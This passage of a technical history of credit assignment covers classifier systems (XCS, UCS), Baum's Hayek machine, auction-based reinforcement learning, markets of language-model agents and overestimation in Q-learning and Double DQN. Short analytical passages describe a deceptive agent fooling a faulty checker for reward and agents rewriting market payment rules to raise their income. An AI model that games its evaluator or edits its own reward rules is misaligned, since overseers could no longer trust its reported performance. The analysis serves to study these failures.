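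Holland's system sometimes worked despite these faults. In 1983 David Goldberg trained a version with 60 rules to control a simulated gas pipeline, and it was effective after about 1000 simulated days. But more often users could not get the behaviour Holland had envisaged, and interest declined.

### What was wrong with strength

In a 1995 paper, Wilson traced many of these problems to the use of strength for two purposes. The system used a rule's strength as a forecast of what the rule would earn, which it needed to choose actions, and the genetic algorithm used the same strength as the rule's fitness when choosing parents.

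When strength is used as fitness, it favours rules for situations with high payoffs. If a correct action earns 1000 in one situation and 100 in another, rules for the first will take over the population, although the system needs both. The usual remedy was to divide each payoff among the rules that acted together. Ten rules that share 1000 have a strength of 100 each, so they no longer crowd out a single rule that earns 100. But then a strength of 100 does not show whether the action will earn 100 or 1000. Wilson also objected that the genetic algorithm could not distinguish an accurate rule with a moderate payoff from an overgeneral rule with the same average. Finally, strength did not specifically favour rules that were both general and accurate, which classifier systems were supposed to discover.

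Holland's first working system, CS-1, built with Judith Reitman in 1978, had come close to the solution. It stored a prediction of each rule's reward and sharply reduced predictions that turned out too high. Overgeneral rules often predicted too much reward, so they had low fitness. When Holland introduced the bucket brigade in 1980, he instead credited rules for their average earnings, which Bull regards with hindsight as perhaps the most significant change between the two systems. However, CS-1's population tended to converge on one or a few rules.

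Other researchers returned to accuracy independently. Lashon Booker measured the consistency of each rule's rewards and made consistent rules more likely to reproduce. Peter Frey and David Slate could not find the right balance of taxes and bids for recognising letters. In 1991 they gave each rule separate scores for accuracy and usefulness, which worked about as well as a well-tuned older method and made suitable settings easier to find.

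### Scoring whole sets of rules

A more radical answer is to give individual rules no credit at all. In the "Pittsburgh" approach, which began with Smith's system LS-1 in 1980, the genetic algorithm works on complete lists of rules. (Holland's kind of system, in which rules compete individually, became known as the "Michigan" approach.) LS-1 scores each list on a number of tasks, copies it in proportion to its score, and then exchanges parts between lists by crossover. Two parents with the rules A, B, C, D, E and a, b, c, d, e might produce A, B, c, d, e and a, b, C, D, E. Crossover can also create a new rule by cutting through the middle of an existing one.

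This deals with both failures. In the example with states X and Y, a list containing only G earns 1000 over the two states, while a list that goes left in X and right in Y earns 1400, so the second list wins regardless of G's average. A parasite can still be copied as part of a successful list, but it cannot take credit from the other rules, since they have no separate accounts. If it makes the list perform worse, it lowers its own chances of being copied. A rule's survival depends on the same number that the designer wants to raise, so the score is "factored" in Wolpert and Tumer's sense.

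LS-1 scores only whole lists of rules, so it loses information about individual rules. If a list has thirty good rules and one bad one, its single score does not show which rule to remove. The genetic algorithm can identify the bad rule only indirectly, by comparing many lists that contain different combinations. Grefenstette notes that LS-1 has no direct way to accumulate knowledge about individual rules, and that it also has trouble keeping cooperating rules together. Rules that are close to each other on a list tend to be inherited together, but cooperating rules may be far apart. Smith tried reversing random sections of the lists to bring them closer, but this helped only slightly.

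The approach also needs many trials. If a population has 100 lists and each must attempt 50 tasks, one round of selection takes 5,000 attempts. A simulator can run that many, but a system that has to learn while it operates, which was Holland's original aim, cannot try out a hundred versions of itself in the same situation. Still, LS-1 learned to solve mazes and played poker successfully against an earlier program. Grefenstette then built RUDI, which combined scores for whole lists with strengths for individual rules, and found that using both could improve learning.

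### How XCS scores a rule

Wilson kept the individual rules but changed what they compete on. His XCS (eXtended Classifier System) built on ZCS, a simplified version of Holland's system that he had published a year earlier. Neither has a message list, so rules do not activate each other with messages, and a parasite like P has no messages that other rules would pay for. XCS gathers all the rules that match the current state, then chooses an action. The matching rules that propose this action form the "action set", and all of them learn from the result.

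Each rule has a prediction *p* of the payoff, an estimate *ε* of its prediction error, and a fitness *F*. When the action has brought a payoff *P*, XCS updates the first two numbers:

*ε* ← *ε* + β(|*P* − *p*| − *ε*)

*p* ← *p* + β(*P* − *p*)

The learning rate β is a number such as 0.2, so each estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the latest observation. XCS then converts the error into an accuracy *κ*. A rule whose error is below a threshold *ε*₀ has an accuracy of 1. Otherwise, in the form that Bull gives,

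*κ* = α(*ε*₀/*ε*)^ν.

The constants α and ν determine how steeply accuracy falls as the error grows. In the next step, XCS divides each rule's accuracy by the total accuracy of the action set. The result is the relative accuracy *κ*′, and fitness moves towards it:

*F* ← *F* + β(*κ*′ − *F*).

(For a rule's first few updates, XCS uses simple averages, so that the starting values matter less.)

The table compares the overgeneral rule G with three rules that each cover only one state. The threshold is 10, α = 0.1 and ν = 5.

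| Rule | Payoff | Prediction | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G: in X or Y, go left | 1000 or 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.0000000003 |
| In X, go left | 1000 | 1000 | 0 | 1 |
| In Y, go left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R: in Y, go right | 400 | 400 | 0 | 1 |

G would compete with R in Holland's system, but in XCS it competes for fitness with the rules that propose the same action. When the system goes left in Y, the action set contains G and the rule that predicts a payoff of 0. That rule is always right, so it gets nearly all the fitness. In X, the same happens with the rule that predicts 1000. XCS then estimates the value of each action by averaging the predictions of the rules that propose it, weighted by fitness. For Y, this gives about 0 for going left and 400 for going right. A strength-based system would have deleted the rule "in Y, go left" as worthless, but in XCS that rule keeps G from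 misleading the system.

A high prediction thus no longer helps a rule to reproduce. If a rule predicts 1000 where the payoff is 400, its error is 600 and its fitness falls sharply, whereas a rule that correctly predicts a payoff of zero can have the highest fitness in its set. In Holland's system, a rule's strength helped it both to win auctions and to reproduce, so a rule that gained strength for any reason gained both kinds of influence. XCS uses predictions to choose actions and fitness to choose parents. A rule's payoff affects its fitness only through the error in its prediction.

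Duplicate rules also do less damage. Each of ten identical accurate rules would receive a tenth of the fitness in its set, but all ten would keep the full prediction of 400. The copies would therefore share the chances to reproduce without changing the prediction the system acts on.

### Why accurate rules become general

Accuracy alone would favour a separate rule for every state, since such a rule never averages over different payoffs. XCS counters this through its genetic algorithm, which picks parents from one action set, a "niche" of rules that apply to the same situation, but deletes rules from the whole population. If two rules are equally accurate, the more general one belongs to more action sets and has more chances to reproduce, so its copies gradually displace those of the specific rule. Wilson at first chose parents from all the matching rules and switched to action sets in 1998.

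Bull gives a formula by Martin Butz and colleagues for the size of this effect. If *s* is the average specificity of the population, the average in an action set is about *s*/(2 − *s*). In a random population where two thirds of the symbols are zeros and ones, the action sets have an average specificity of about 0.67/1.33, or one half. Parents are therefore more general than the rules that deletion removes. Mutation tends to make such rules more specific, and accuracy-based fitness works against rules that are too general.

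Wilson tested XCS on multiplexers, a family of logic puzzles. In the smallest common version, the input has six digits. The first two form an address that points to one of the other four, and the correct answer is the digit at that address. For the input 100010, the address 10 points to the third of the digits 0010, so the answer is 1. A rule can ignore the three remaining digits by using the condition 10##1#, which covers eight inputs. Eight such rules give all the correct answers, and another eight predict the payoff of the wrong ones. A complete solution therefore needs 16 rules to cover 128 combinations of input and answer. The rules in Wilson's runs evolved towards this maximally general form.

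He also tested XCS in a maze, where it had to learn from delayed rewards. ZCS had earlier performed well but not optimally on such problems. Later researchers found that XCS could solve several standard problems optimally, and Butz proved that it can learn a certain class of logical functions with high probability in a number of steps that grows polynomially with problem size.

Accuracy-based fitness probably explains much of XCS's advantage, but the systems compared also differed in other ways, including the choice of parents within niches. Older methods sometimes performed as well. NEWBOOLE, a strength-based system for tasks in which the correct answer is available during training, was competitive with XCS on a set of yes-or-no classification problems. ZCS, with careful settings, also solved several well-known test problems optimally.

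### Where accuracy fails

*Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* (Kovacs, 2004) compares XCS with a strength-based version of it and distinguishes between "strong" and "fit" overgeneral rules. An overgeneral rule is strong if it has higher strength than a correct rule it competes with for action, and fit if it has higher fitness than that rule. In a strength-based system, these are the same. In XCS, the rule G is still strong because it predicts a higher payoff than R, 500 against 400, but it is not fit.

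Kovacs also shows how to design an overgeneral rule that is fit in XCS, which requires rewards that vary more in some states than in others. Suppose going right always earns 500 in state V but earns 0 or 800 with equal probability in state W. A rule for W alone makes the best possible prediction, the average of 400, and still has an error of 400 every time. A rule that covers both states predicts 450. Its error is 50 in V and averages 400 in W, or 225 overall. With ν = 5, this makes it about 18 times as accurate as the specific rule, so it gets about 95% of the fitness shared between the two rules in W.

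The rule has gained fitness in W from its easy predictions in V. Going right in W is worth 400, but XCS now estimates it at about 445, so it wrongly chooses right if going left always earns 430. XCS uses error as a sign of overgenerality, but error also comes from chance, and XCS has no way to separate the two sources. Christopher Stone and Bull found that ZCS did better than XCS in some kinds of noisy task, as one would expect from this argument. Strength-based systems therefore go wrong when average payoffs are uneven, and XCS when variability is.

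The payoff used to score rules can also be wrong. If an action leads to another state instead of ending the task, XCS trains the rules on a bootstrapped target, which includes its own estimate for the best action in the next state. These targets tend to be too high because XCS always takes the highest estimate. Suppose the target is consistently 720 where the true value is 450. A rule that predicts 720 then has no error and full fitness, while a rule that predicts 450 looks inaccurate. Real rewards at the end of the task eventually correct the estimates, one step at a time, but until then XCS scores rules on how well they agree with the rest of the system.

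XCS can also have trouble getting started. Each of its first rules must be general enough to match some inputs, but if nearly all are far too general, they are about equally inaccurate, and selection has no better rules to favour. Because XCS learns the value of every action in every state, it also uses rules and training time on actions that are never worth taking.

Without the message list to hold internal messages, the basic XCS can react only to what it senses at the moment, so it cannot distinguish two places in a maze that look the same. Pier Luca Lanzi and Wilson solved some mazes of this kind in 2000 by adding a small memory that the rules could read and change.

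### XCS since then

By the time of Bull's 2014 history, accuracy-based fitness had become the defining feature of modern classifier systems. Researchers had extended XCS to group unlabelled data and approximate mathematical functions. They had also replaced its strings of symbols with conditions made of numerical ranges, logical expressions or small neural networks. A 2010 survey found XCS still robust for classifying data.

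One descendant, UCS, removes the dependence on the system's own predictions. It is meant for tasks in which the correct answer is available during training as ground truth that the rules cannot influence. It measures a rule's accuracy as the share of matching cases that the rule classifies correctly. UCS also keeps only rules with high payoffs and does not map the value of wrong answers. It learned faster than XCS on several benchmarks, although XCS did better on a few real-world datasets. Bull reports that XCS probably did better there because UCS did not divide fitness among the rules in a niche. When its designers added XCS's relative accuracy calculation, UCS improved, especially on data with some classes much rarer than others.

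Most of machine learning turned instead to backpropagation, which computes the gradients for gradient descent in neural networks. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes it as the correct version of what the bucket brigade attempted. Like the bucket brigade, it passes credit back along a chain, but it gives none to a part whose changes would make no difference to the final result. Backpropagation requires a result that the program can differentiate with respect to its parts. Neither an auction among rules with discrete conditions nor a reward from an environment whose workings are unknown provides one.

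## The Hayek machine, a market with conserved money and ownership

Holland's rules paid each other, but they seldom formed stable chains of more than a few steps. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, blame Holland's economy, which let a rule earn money while making the system worse. Many rules are active when a reward arrives, and none clearly owns it, so rules that did nothing to produce the reward can collect it too. Baum and Durdanovic see the same lack of property rights in Eurisko.

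Their alternative is the Hayek machine, which Baum had first proposed in 1996 and which bears the name of the economist Friedrich Hayek. Its agents are small programs, each with an account, and they trade under two conditions:

- Conservation: whatever one agent pays, another receives, so trading cannot create or destroy money.
- Ownership: one agent at a time owns the whole world. Only the owner can act and collect rewards, until it sells the world to the highest bidder.

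According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025), Jürgen Schmidhuber added conservation of money to Holland's scheme in the 1980s, and Baum later added strict ownership.

In each auction, every agent simulates its program on the current state and computes what is in effect an estimate of the resulting state's value. It bids this estimate, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, carries out its actions, and receives any reward and the next winner's payment. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

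An agent that becomes rich enough creates a mutated copy of itself, provides the starting capital from its own account, and later receives about a tenth of the copy's profits. If the copy's wealth falls below its starting capital, the system deletes the copy and returns its remaining money to the creator. All agents pay a small tax on computing time.

### Why a parasite loses money

Suppose agent A prepares the world and agent B finishes the task, for a reward of 100. A bids 60 for the initial state, and B bids 90 for the state that A produces. A therefore pays 60 and receives 90, a profit of 30, while B pays 90 and receives 100, a profit of 10. (A's 60 goes out of the system, since there is no previous owner to pay.)

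A parasite P now joins the market with a program that leaves the world unchanged. To act between A and B, it must outbid B, say with 91. It pays A 91 and then sells the world to B for 90, so each time P loses 1 and A gains 1. If P instead damages the state so that B bids only 20, P loses 71. If P bids less than 90, it never acts and earns nothing. It also can't claim part of the final reward, because B owns the world when the reward arrives. In Holland's system, P could take half of A's income by posting the same message as A, but here it has to buy A's work before it can sell it.

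This protection depends on B bidding close to the state's value. A duplicate of B that bids 95 would win every auction and earn 5 each time, although the system would still earn only 100. Another duplicate could then bid 98. As the bids approach 100, the profit disappears and A's income approaches the full value of the state it produces. Competition therefore corrects the inflated credit only after enough competitors have arrived.

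Baum and Durdanovic publish one sequence of bids from Rush Hour, a puzzle game in which the player slides cars around a grid to let one of them out. The winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the reward was 13. The first three winners made profits of 0.6, 1.8 and 4.5. A fourth agent won the last two auctions. It paid the 13.9 to itself, so overall it spent 13.7 and received 13. It had overestimated the state's value and took the loss, though it made a profit on other puzzles.

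### Blocks World

The main test was a stacking task with four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a template, and the other three contain the same blocks in random order. The learner must copy the template onto the second stack by moving blocks from the top of one stack to another, and then declare that it is done. It receives a reward only if the copy is complete. Training begins with one block and moves on to larger problems as the system improves.

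In the best run, with three colours, Hayek solved almost 90% of problems with a template of 200 blocks. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence, and the only reward came at the end. The population had evolved a division of labour in which a few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the second stack, about a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of adding blocks, and "closers" declared the task done. A stacker's bid rose with the number of correct blocks its moves would leave, so the stacker that made the most progress usually won.

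Other learners did far worse. A neural network trained to estimate the value of states solved problems of up to four blocks, or up to eight when given NumCorrect, a hand-written function that counts the correct blocks from the bottom of the stack. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, solved 70% of three-block problems and 30% of four-block problems. The comparison with genetic programming is fairer, because it used the same programming language as the Hayek machine. The neural network had an easier task, because it did not have to recognise when it was done, but it saw only the top five blocks of each stack.

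Hayek's 200-block result also relied on NumCorrect, which is close to a ready-made value function. Without it, Hayek evolved an approximation of NumCorrect and solved problems of about 50 blocks. Baum and Durdanovic then added an instruction that chooses at random between two pieces of code, so that a large change could evolve in stages. With this instruction, Hayek discovered the exact formula for NumCorrect, but computing it was so slow that Hayek had reached only 20 blocks after a week.

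Earlier versions needed even more help. The version in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) used simple rules like Holland's and solved large problems only with rewards for partial progress. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports efficient solutions to problems of any size when the system had such rewards and some simple features.

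Baum and Durdanovic explain that simple rules struggled because a rule stays solvent only if the rules that follow it bid more on average. A programmer who wants wrong blocks removed first would give the cleaning rule a high bid, but that rule would then sell to stacking rules with lower bids and go broke. Much like strength in Holland's system, the bid determines both which rule goes first and how much that rule pays. Programs that compute their bids from the state can avoid this conflict, since a stacker can bid little at first and more once the stack is clean.

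Results on harder puzzles were mixed. Hayek solved 15 of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles across all runs, but at most nine in any single run. Genetic programming solved none of them in full. Hayek also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, then stopped improving.

### Breaking the two conditions

When Baum and Durdanovic gave new agents money from outside the system, or a bug in the code created money, agents evolved to exploit this source and stopped cooperating on the task. The system also failed when the computing tax exceeded a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction, because money drained away until only essentially random agents remained. They give no performance figures for these runs, but their theory predicts these failures.

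To violate ownership, they picked each winner by lottery, with chances proportional to the bids, as some classifier systems do. A low bidder could then take the world from an owner that valued it more. This version never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

This experiment is less conclusive, because a lottery also picks worse actions. Suppose one stacker can raise the number of correct blocks from 50 to 51, while 999 others would leave it at 50, and all bid in proportion to the result. Selling to the highest bidder selects the useful stacker every time, but a lottery selects it about once in a thousand auctions, so performance would collapse even if every payment were right. A better test of whether ownership protects credit would share the final reward among recent winners while still selling to the highest bidder.

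### Making honest bids worthwhile

Hayek relies on evolution to produce accurate bids. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues looked for an auction in which accurate bids are also in each agent's interest. If an agent values a state at 8 and its only rival bids 6, then under Hayek's rules it should bid just over 6. In a second-price, or Vickrey, auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. The agent would then pay 6 whether it bid 7 or 8, so it gains nothing by bidding less than its true value. Bidding more than 8 would change the result only if the rival also bid more than 8, and the agent would then pay more than the state is worth to it.

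In their system, each agent controls one action and learns how much to bid in each state. The winner's profit is

reward + discount × highest bid in the next state − second-highest bid in the present state.

Their theorem concerns the Q-value of an action, which is the future reward if the system takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. If every agent bids its action's Q-value, the bids form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can do better by changing only its own bid. The highest bidder then always has the best action. For tasks of limited length, the proof works backwards from the last step, where an action's value is its reward, so an honest bid equals that reward. An agent one step earlier can therefore count on selling the next state for its value, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

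However, the second-price rule breaks conservation, because the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. If these bids are 100 and 8, the sale creates 92 units of money, and earlier agents learn to steer towards a state whose price is a bubble. Chang and colleagues therefore include two copies, or clones, of every agent. Clones value a state equally, so at the honest equilibrium the two highest bids are equal and the sale creates no money.

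The theorem shows that an honest equilibrium exists, but agents may settle into a different one. Suppose two agents value a state at 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0. The first wins, pays the other's bid of 0 and gains 1. The second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change. Clones do not rule this out if they can bid independently, since one could bid 100 and the other 0. But Chang and colleagues gave both clones the same weights, so if one learns to bid 100, the other does too, and the winner pays about 100 for something worth 1. Sharing weights therefore discourages overbidding, though in practice clones with separate weights performed about as well.

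They tested several payment rules on a chain of six states with a reward of 0.8 at the far end. With second-price payments, the agent for going left sometimes outbid the agent for going right, even with clones. Agents drew their bids at random from learned distributions, so two clones rarely bid the same amount, and the difference between their bids still created money. The best version paid the seller only what the buyer paid. With clones, it learned fastest and its bids came closest to the true Q-values, but its bids fell almost to zero without them.

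In a navigation task with two rooms, the cloned market also adapted faster than a conventional learner when the reward moved to a different goal. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) attributes this kind of advantage to separate feedback for each decision. In a three-step task where only the last step changed, the market relearned 13.9 times more efficiently than PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, although both had learned the original task at a similar speed.

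### Markets of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revives the Hayek machine with language models. All the agents share one frozen model and differ only in their prompts, which specify when to act and what to do. The highest bidder acts and pays the previous winner, and the last agent to act receives the reward. Between tasks, the system charges rent, deletes bankrupt agents, and writes new prompts by varying those of rich agents or correcting those of failed ones.

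On a set of competition mathematics problems, agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to a best result of 57.0%, while a single unrestricted agent with the same model scored 51.9%. The limited agents' reported mean was 43.9%, below the single agent, though early stages of training may have pulled it down. On financial research questions, the market averaged 52.5% and a single agent 45.0%. Without the auction, the market averaged 48.0%, but the test had only 20 questions, so the difference is less than one question. Removing the step that corrects failed agents lowered the average much further, to 26.0%. The evidence for the market as a way to assign credit is therefore weaker than the evidence for evolving the prompts. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the societies have also been small, with 10 to 17 agents, and that a comparison with single models using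 equal compute is still to come.

Each new agent bids slightly more than its current competitors the first time it is eligible, and keeps that bid from then on. This rule guarantees every newcomer a trial, and it worked better than letting the language model choose bids or making them proportional to wealth. Qi and colleagues argue that bids approach true values over time, because agents that overbid go bankrupt and agents that win with low bids attract competitors. Their proof follows an agent's wins in one kind of situation, so it does not cover an agent whose profits in one situation offset its losses in another.

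The overgeneral rule G from Holland's system is such an agent. Going left earns it 1000 in state X and nothing in Y, so with a fixed bid of 450 it makes an average profit of 50. The correct agent for Y, which would earn 400 there, has to enter with a bid of 451. It loses 51 every time it wins the bidding and goes bankrupt, although the system needs it. If a specialist for X arrives first, it takes over the only state where G makes a profit. G then goes bankrupt, and the agent for Y can enter with a lower bid.

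Newcomers can also inflate the credit of other agents. They start with money from outside the system, an arrangement that destroyed cooperation in Hayek, and if they bid too much, that money goes to whichever agent acted before them. Qi and colleagues limit this by restoring the survivors' balances and replaying the task when an agent goes bankrupt, but this doesn't reverse payments from earlier tasks. In Hayek, a newcomer that overpays also enriches the seller, but the money comes from the newcomer's creator.

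### Cartels and mistaken rewards

Conserving money prevents one obvious form of collusion. If two agents sell the world back and forth at rising prices, one gains exactly what the other loses, so the pair can profit only from a reward or a sale to an outsider. Qi and colleagues prove that the market eventually eliminates a cartel if the cartel and every smaller group that might survive from it lose money in dealings with outsiders. They concede that a profitable cartel can persist or even become a monopoly.

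For instance, if every agent able to finish a task bids 20 for a state worth 100, the agent that prepared it receives a fifth of its value. A newcomer with the same ability could break the cartel by bidding 21. In the financial research task, an agent with access to all the tools multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight, so broad ability alone did not produce a monopoly. An owner can also refuse to sell and block everyone else. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner a small share of its wealth at every step.

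Neither condition helps if the reward is wrong. Suppose a faulty checker pays 100 for a persuasive wrong answer, just as it does for a correct one, and an honest agent solves 60% of the problems. The honest agent can afford to bid at most 60, while an agent that always fools the checker can bid almost 100. The deceptive agent wins the auctions and passes most of its income to the agents that set up its deception. The market spreads the checker's error backwards along the chain, even though every payment follows the rules.

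John reports that Su hopes future agents will evaluate their own performance and propose changes to the market's rules. Unless the payment rules were protected from such changes, an agent could raise its income by rewriting them, just as Eurisko's heuristics could rewrite the code that gave them credit.

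## Q-learning and actor-critic, where choices follow errors in estimated value

In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the components are actions. An action's credit is its estimated value, which can rise by luck alone. Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimate, much as an auction goes to the highest bidder, who has often overestimated the prize. Economists call this the winner's curse. In the Hayek machine, an agent that overestimated a state's value paid for the mistake from its own account. Actions in Q-learning have no accounts to charge, and the inflated estimate is then used to train other estimates.

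Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the future reward from each action *a* in each state *s*, assuming the best choices afterwards. When an action brings a reward *r* and leads to a new state *s*′, Q-learning moves its estimate part of the way towards

target = *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′),

where γ is the discount and the maximum is the highest estimate for any action *a*′ in the new state. (XCS trains its rules on the same kind of target.)

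### The highest of several estimates

Suppose the new state offers ten actions, all truly worth 5, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the maximum comes from whichever action is currently most overestimated, so it is too high on average.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this bias. Suppose *m* actions have equal values and independent errors, spread evenly between −*e* and *e*. The errors cut this interval, which has a length of 2*e*, into *m* + 1 gaps with the same average length. The largest error lies one gap below the top, so its average is

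*e* − 2*e*/(*m* + 1) = *e*(*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1).

The average overestimate is a third of *e* for two actions, 0.82*e* for ten and 0.98*e* for a hundred. In the example, the maximum averages 5.82 instead of 5.

The bias shrinks when one action is clearly better than the rest. If the best action's true value exceeds every other by more than 2*e*, no combination of errors can change which estimate is highest, and the highest estimate is correct on average. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the most trouble in navigation, where many small movements lead to almost equally good places, and less in games, where a position usually has few good moves.

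The highest of several value estimates can be too high even without random noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted a curve to exact values for each of ten equally good actions, using different sample points for each. The curves differed from the true values between the sample points, and the highest of the ten was too high almost everywhere. If the errors for equally good actions sum to zero but are not all zero, at least one must be positive, so the highest estimate is too high regardless of what caused the errors.

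### How bootstrapping carries the error backwards

An inflated maximum does more harm because it spreads to earlier states. It enters the target for the previous state, and that state's estimate enters the target for the one before it. For example, the last action on a path to a goal might earn a reward of 1, with a discount of 0.95 and ten equally good actions in every state along the way. If the estimates of those actions have errors of up to 0.1, the maximum is too high by *c* = 0.082 on average.

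One step before the last, the correct value is 0.95, but the target averages 0.95 × (1 + 0.082) = 1.03. In general, the estimate at each step is

γ × (estimate at the next step + *c*).

Ten steps from the goal, the estimate is 1.22 and the correct value is 0.60. Farther away, the estimate approaches 1.55 while the correct value approaches zero. The estimates rise with distance from the goal, so an agent that follows them moves away from it. If every value were too high by the same amount, the error would be harmless because the ranking of actions would not change.

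Thrun and Schwartz show that the order reverses whenever the discount is above 1/(1 + *c*), which is 0.924 in this example. A smaller discount avoids the reversal but gives less weight to distant rewards. In their own test, a simulated robot with five possible movements had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Their best learning method failed completely at discounts of 0.98 and above. One type of neural network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no policy could earn more than 1.

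### One estimate chooses, another scores

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, removed the upward bias by keeping two tables of estimates, A and B. After each step, the algorithm chooses at random which table to update, so the two learn from separate experiences. When it updates A, the target is

*r* + γ Q_B(*s*′, *a*\*), where *a*\* is the action with the highest estimate in A.

Random error in table A can still affect which action is chosen, but the score comes from table B. Because B learned from other experiences, its error for the chosen action is zero on average, whichever action that is. Decoupled approval relies on the same kind of independence, since the supervisor scores an action drawn independently of the one the agent carries out.

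However, double Q-learning can underestimate values. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8, and each estimate is too high or too low by 3 with equal probability. The first estimate is then 13 or 7, and the second is 11 or 5. In the four equally likely combinations, the highest estimates are 13, 13, 11 and 7. Their average is 11, so Q-learning overestimates the best action by 1. Double Q-learning uses table A to pick an action and table B to score it. The action picked is the better one in three of the four cases. Table B's estimates are correct on average, so the average score is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 8 = 9.5, which is 0.5 too low because the worse action is sometimes picked. This bias disappears if all actions are equally good.

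Van Hasselt tested both methods on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option to walk away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 rounds of updating every option, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. When the learning rate declined more slowly, the estimate was still about $9.60. The estimates grow this large because every bet leads back to the same table. With a discount factor of 0.95, a steady one-dollar bias in the maximum would compound until each bet seemed worth about $18. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

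In a second test, on a small grid with random rewards, double Q-learning earned far more than Q-learning, yet after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly closer to the correct value than Q-learning's. It had improved the ranking of actions, and the agent needs only that ranking to choose between them.

With a table of values and unlimited trials of every action, both algorithms eventually reach the correct answer. A neural network that must generalise from limited data always has some error in its estimates, and taking the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated.

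### Double DQN and its delayed copy

DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from screen images, combined Q-learning with a neural network. It stores its past steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples of them. A second network, the target network, supplies the estimates used in the training targets. DQN doesn't train this network but overwrites it with a copy of the main network every 10,000 steps, so that the targets stay fixed between copies.

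Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates grew enormously. In Pong, DQN played perfectly even though its estimates were slightly too high.

Their remedy, Double DQN, changes only how the target value is calculated. The main network chooses the next action, and the target network scores it. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. When games began from positions taken from human play, which makes memorised sequences of moves less useful, it rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. Both algorithms used the same settings, chosen for DQN, so the change of target must account for the gain.

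Double DQN separates the two estimates less than double Q-learning does, because the network that scores actions is an older copy of the one that chooses them. If the main network has overrated an action for a long time, so has the copy. Immediately after each update of the copy, the two networks are identical, and Double DQN is then the same as ordinary Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues knew this, so their tuned version updates the copy only every 30,000 steps.

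### Training two estimates separately

Ten years later, in *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) returned to the original design and broke it down into three separations. Double DQN has only one, the use of different estimates for choosing and scoring actions. Their algorithm also trains both estimates, each on targets scored by the other, and gives them different samples from the replay memory. In the standard version, the two estimates share every network layer except the last. The researchers also tried sharing fewer layers, or none, and compared all versions on 57 Atari games.

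| Version | What the two estimates share | Score relative to Double DQN | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | One is a delayed copy of the other | – | Too high in 56 games |
| Deep Double Q-learning | All layers but the last | +31% | Mostly too high, but less than Double DQN in 42 games |
| With longer branches | Only the image-processing layers | +32% | Often too low |
| With two networks | No layers | +23% | Often too low, and lowest overall |

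The scores are averages over the middle half of all results. The bias is the difference between the predicted values and the rewards the agent later earned. The standard version beat Double DQN in 47 games.

Overestimation fell with each additional layer that was no longer shared between the two estimates, which is good evidence that shared parameters helped cause it. Sharing data mattered too. The standard version draws separate samples from a common memory, so both estimates eventually train on many of the same steps. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each estimate its own memory in a test on 11 games, the remaining bias moved closer to zero.

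However, the agents did not always play better. With separate memories, the standard version scored slightly worse and the version with two networks much worse. Separate memories give each estimate half as much experience to learn from, and in the two-network version each network also has to learn to interpret the screen on its own. The standard version's lower bias does not seem to come only from slower learning. It normally makes half as many updates as Double DQN, but it still overestimated less when it made as many. Slowing Double DQN down also did not improve its scores.

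### An actor that climbs its critic

Q-learning compares all the actions in a state, which is impossible if an action is, say, an exact force for each of a robot's joints. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to find actions that the critic rates highly. In the version called the deterministic policy gradient, the actor π with parameters φ produces one action for each state, *a* = π_φ(*s*), and the critic Q with parameters θ scores it. The update is

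φ ← φ + α E[∇_a Q_θ(*s*, *a*) ∇_φ π_φ(*s*)], with *a* = π_φ(*s*).

The first gradient shows how to change the action to raise the critic's estimate. The second shows how to change the actor's parameters to move the action in that direction. E is an average over states, and α is the step size.

For example, suppose the critic's formula is Q = *b* − (*a* − 3)², where *b* is a parameter of the critic, currently 10, and the actor chooses *a* = 1. The slope with respect to *a* is 4, so with α = 0.1 the action moves to 1.4. Repeated steps bring it to 3, where the slope is zero and the action stops changing.

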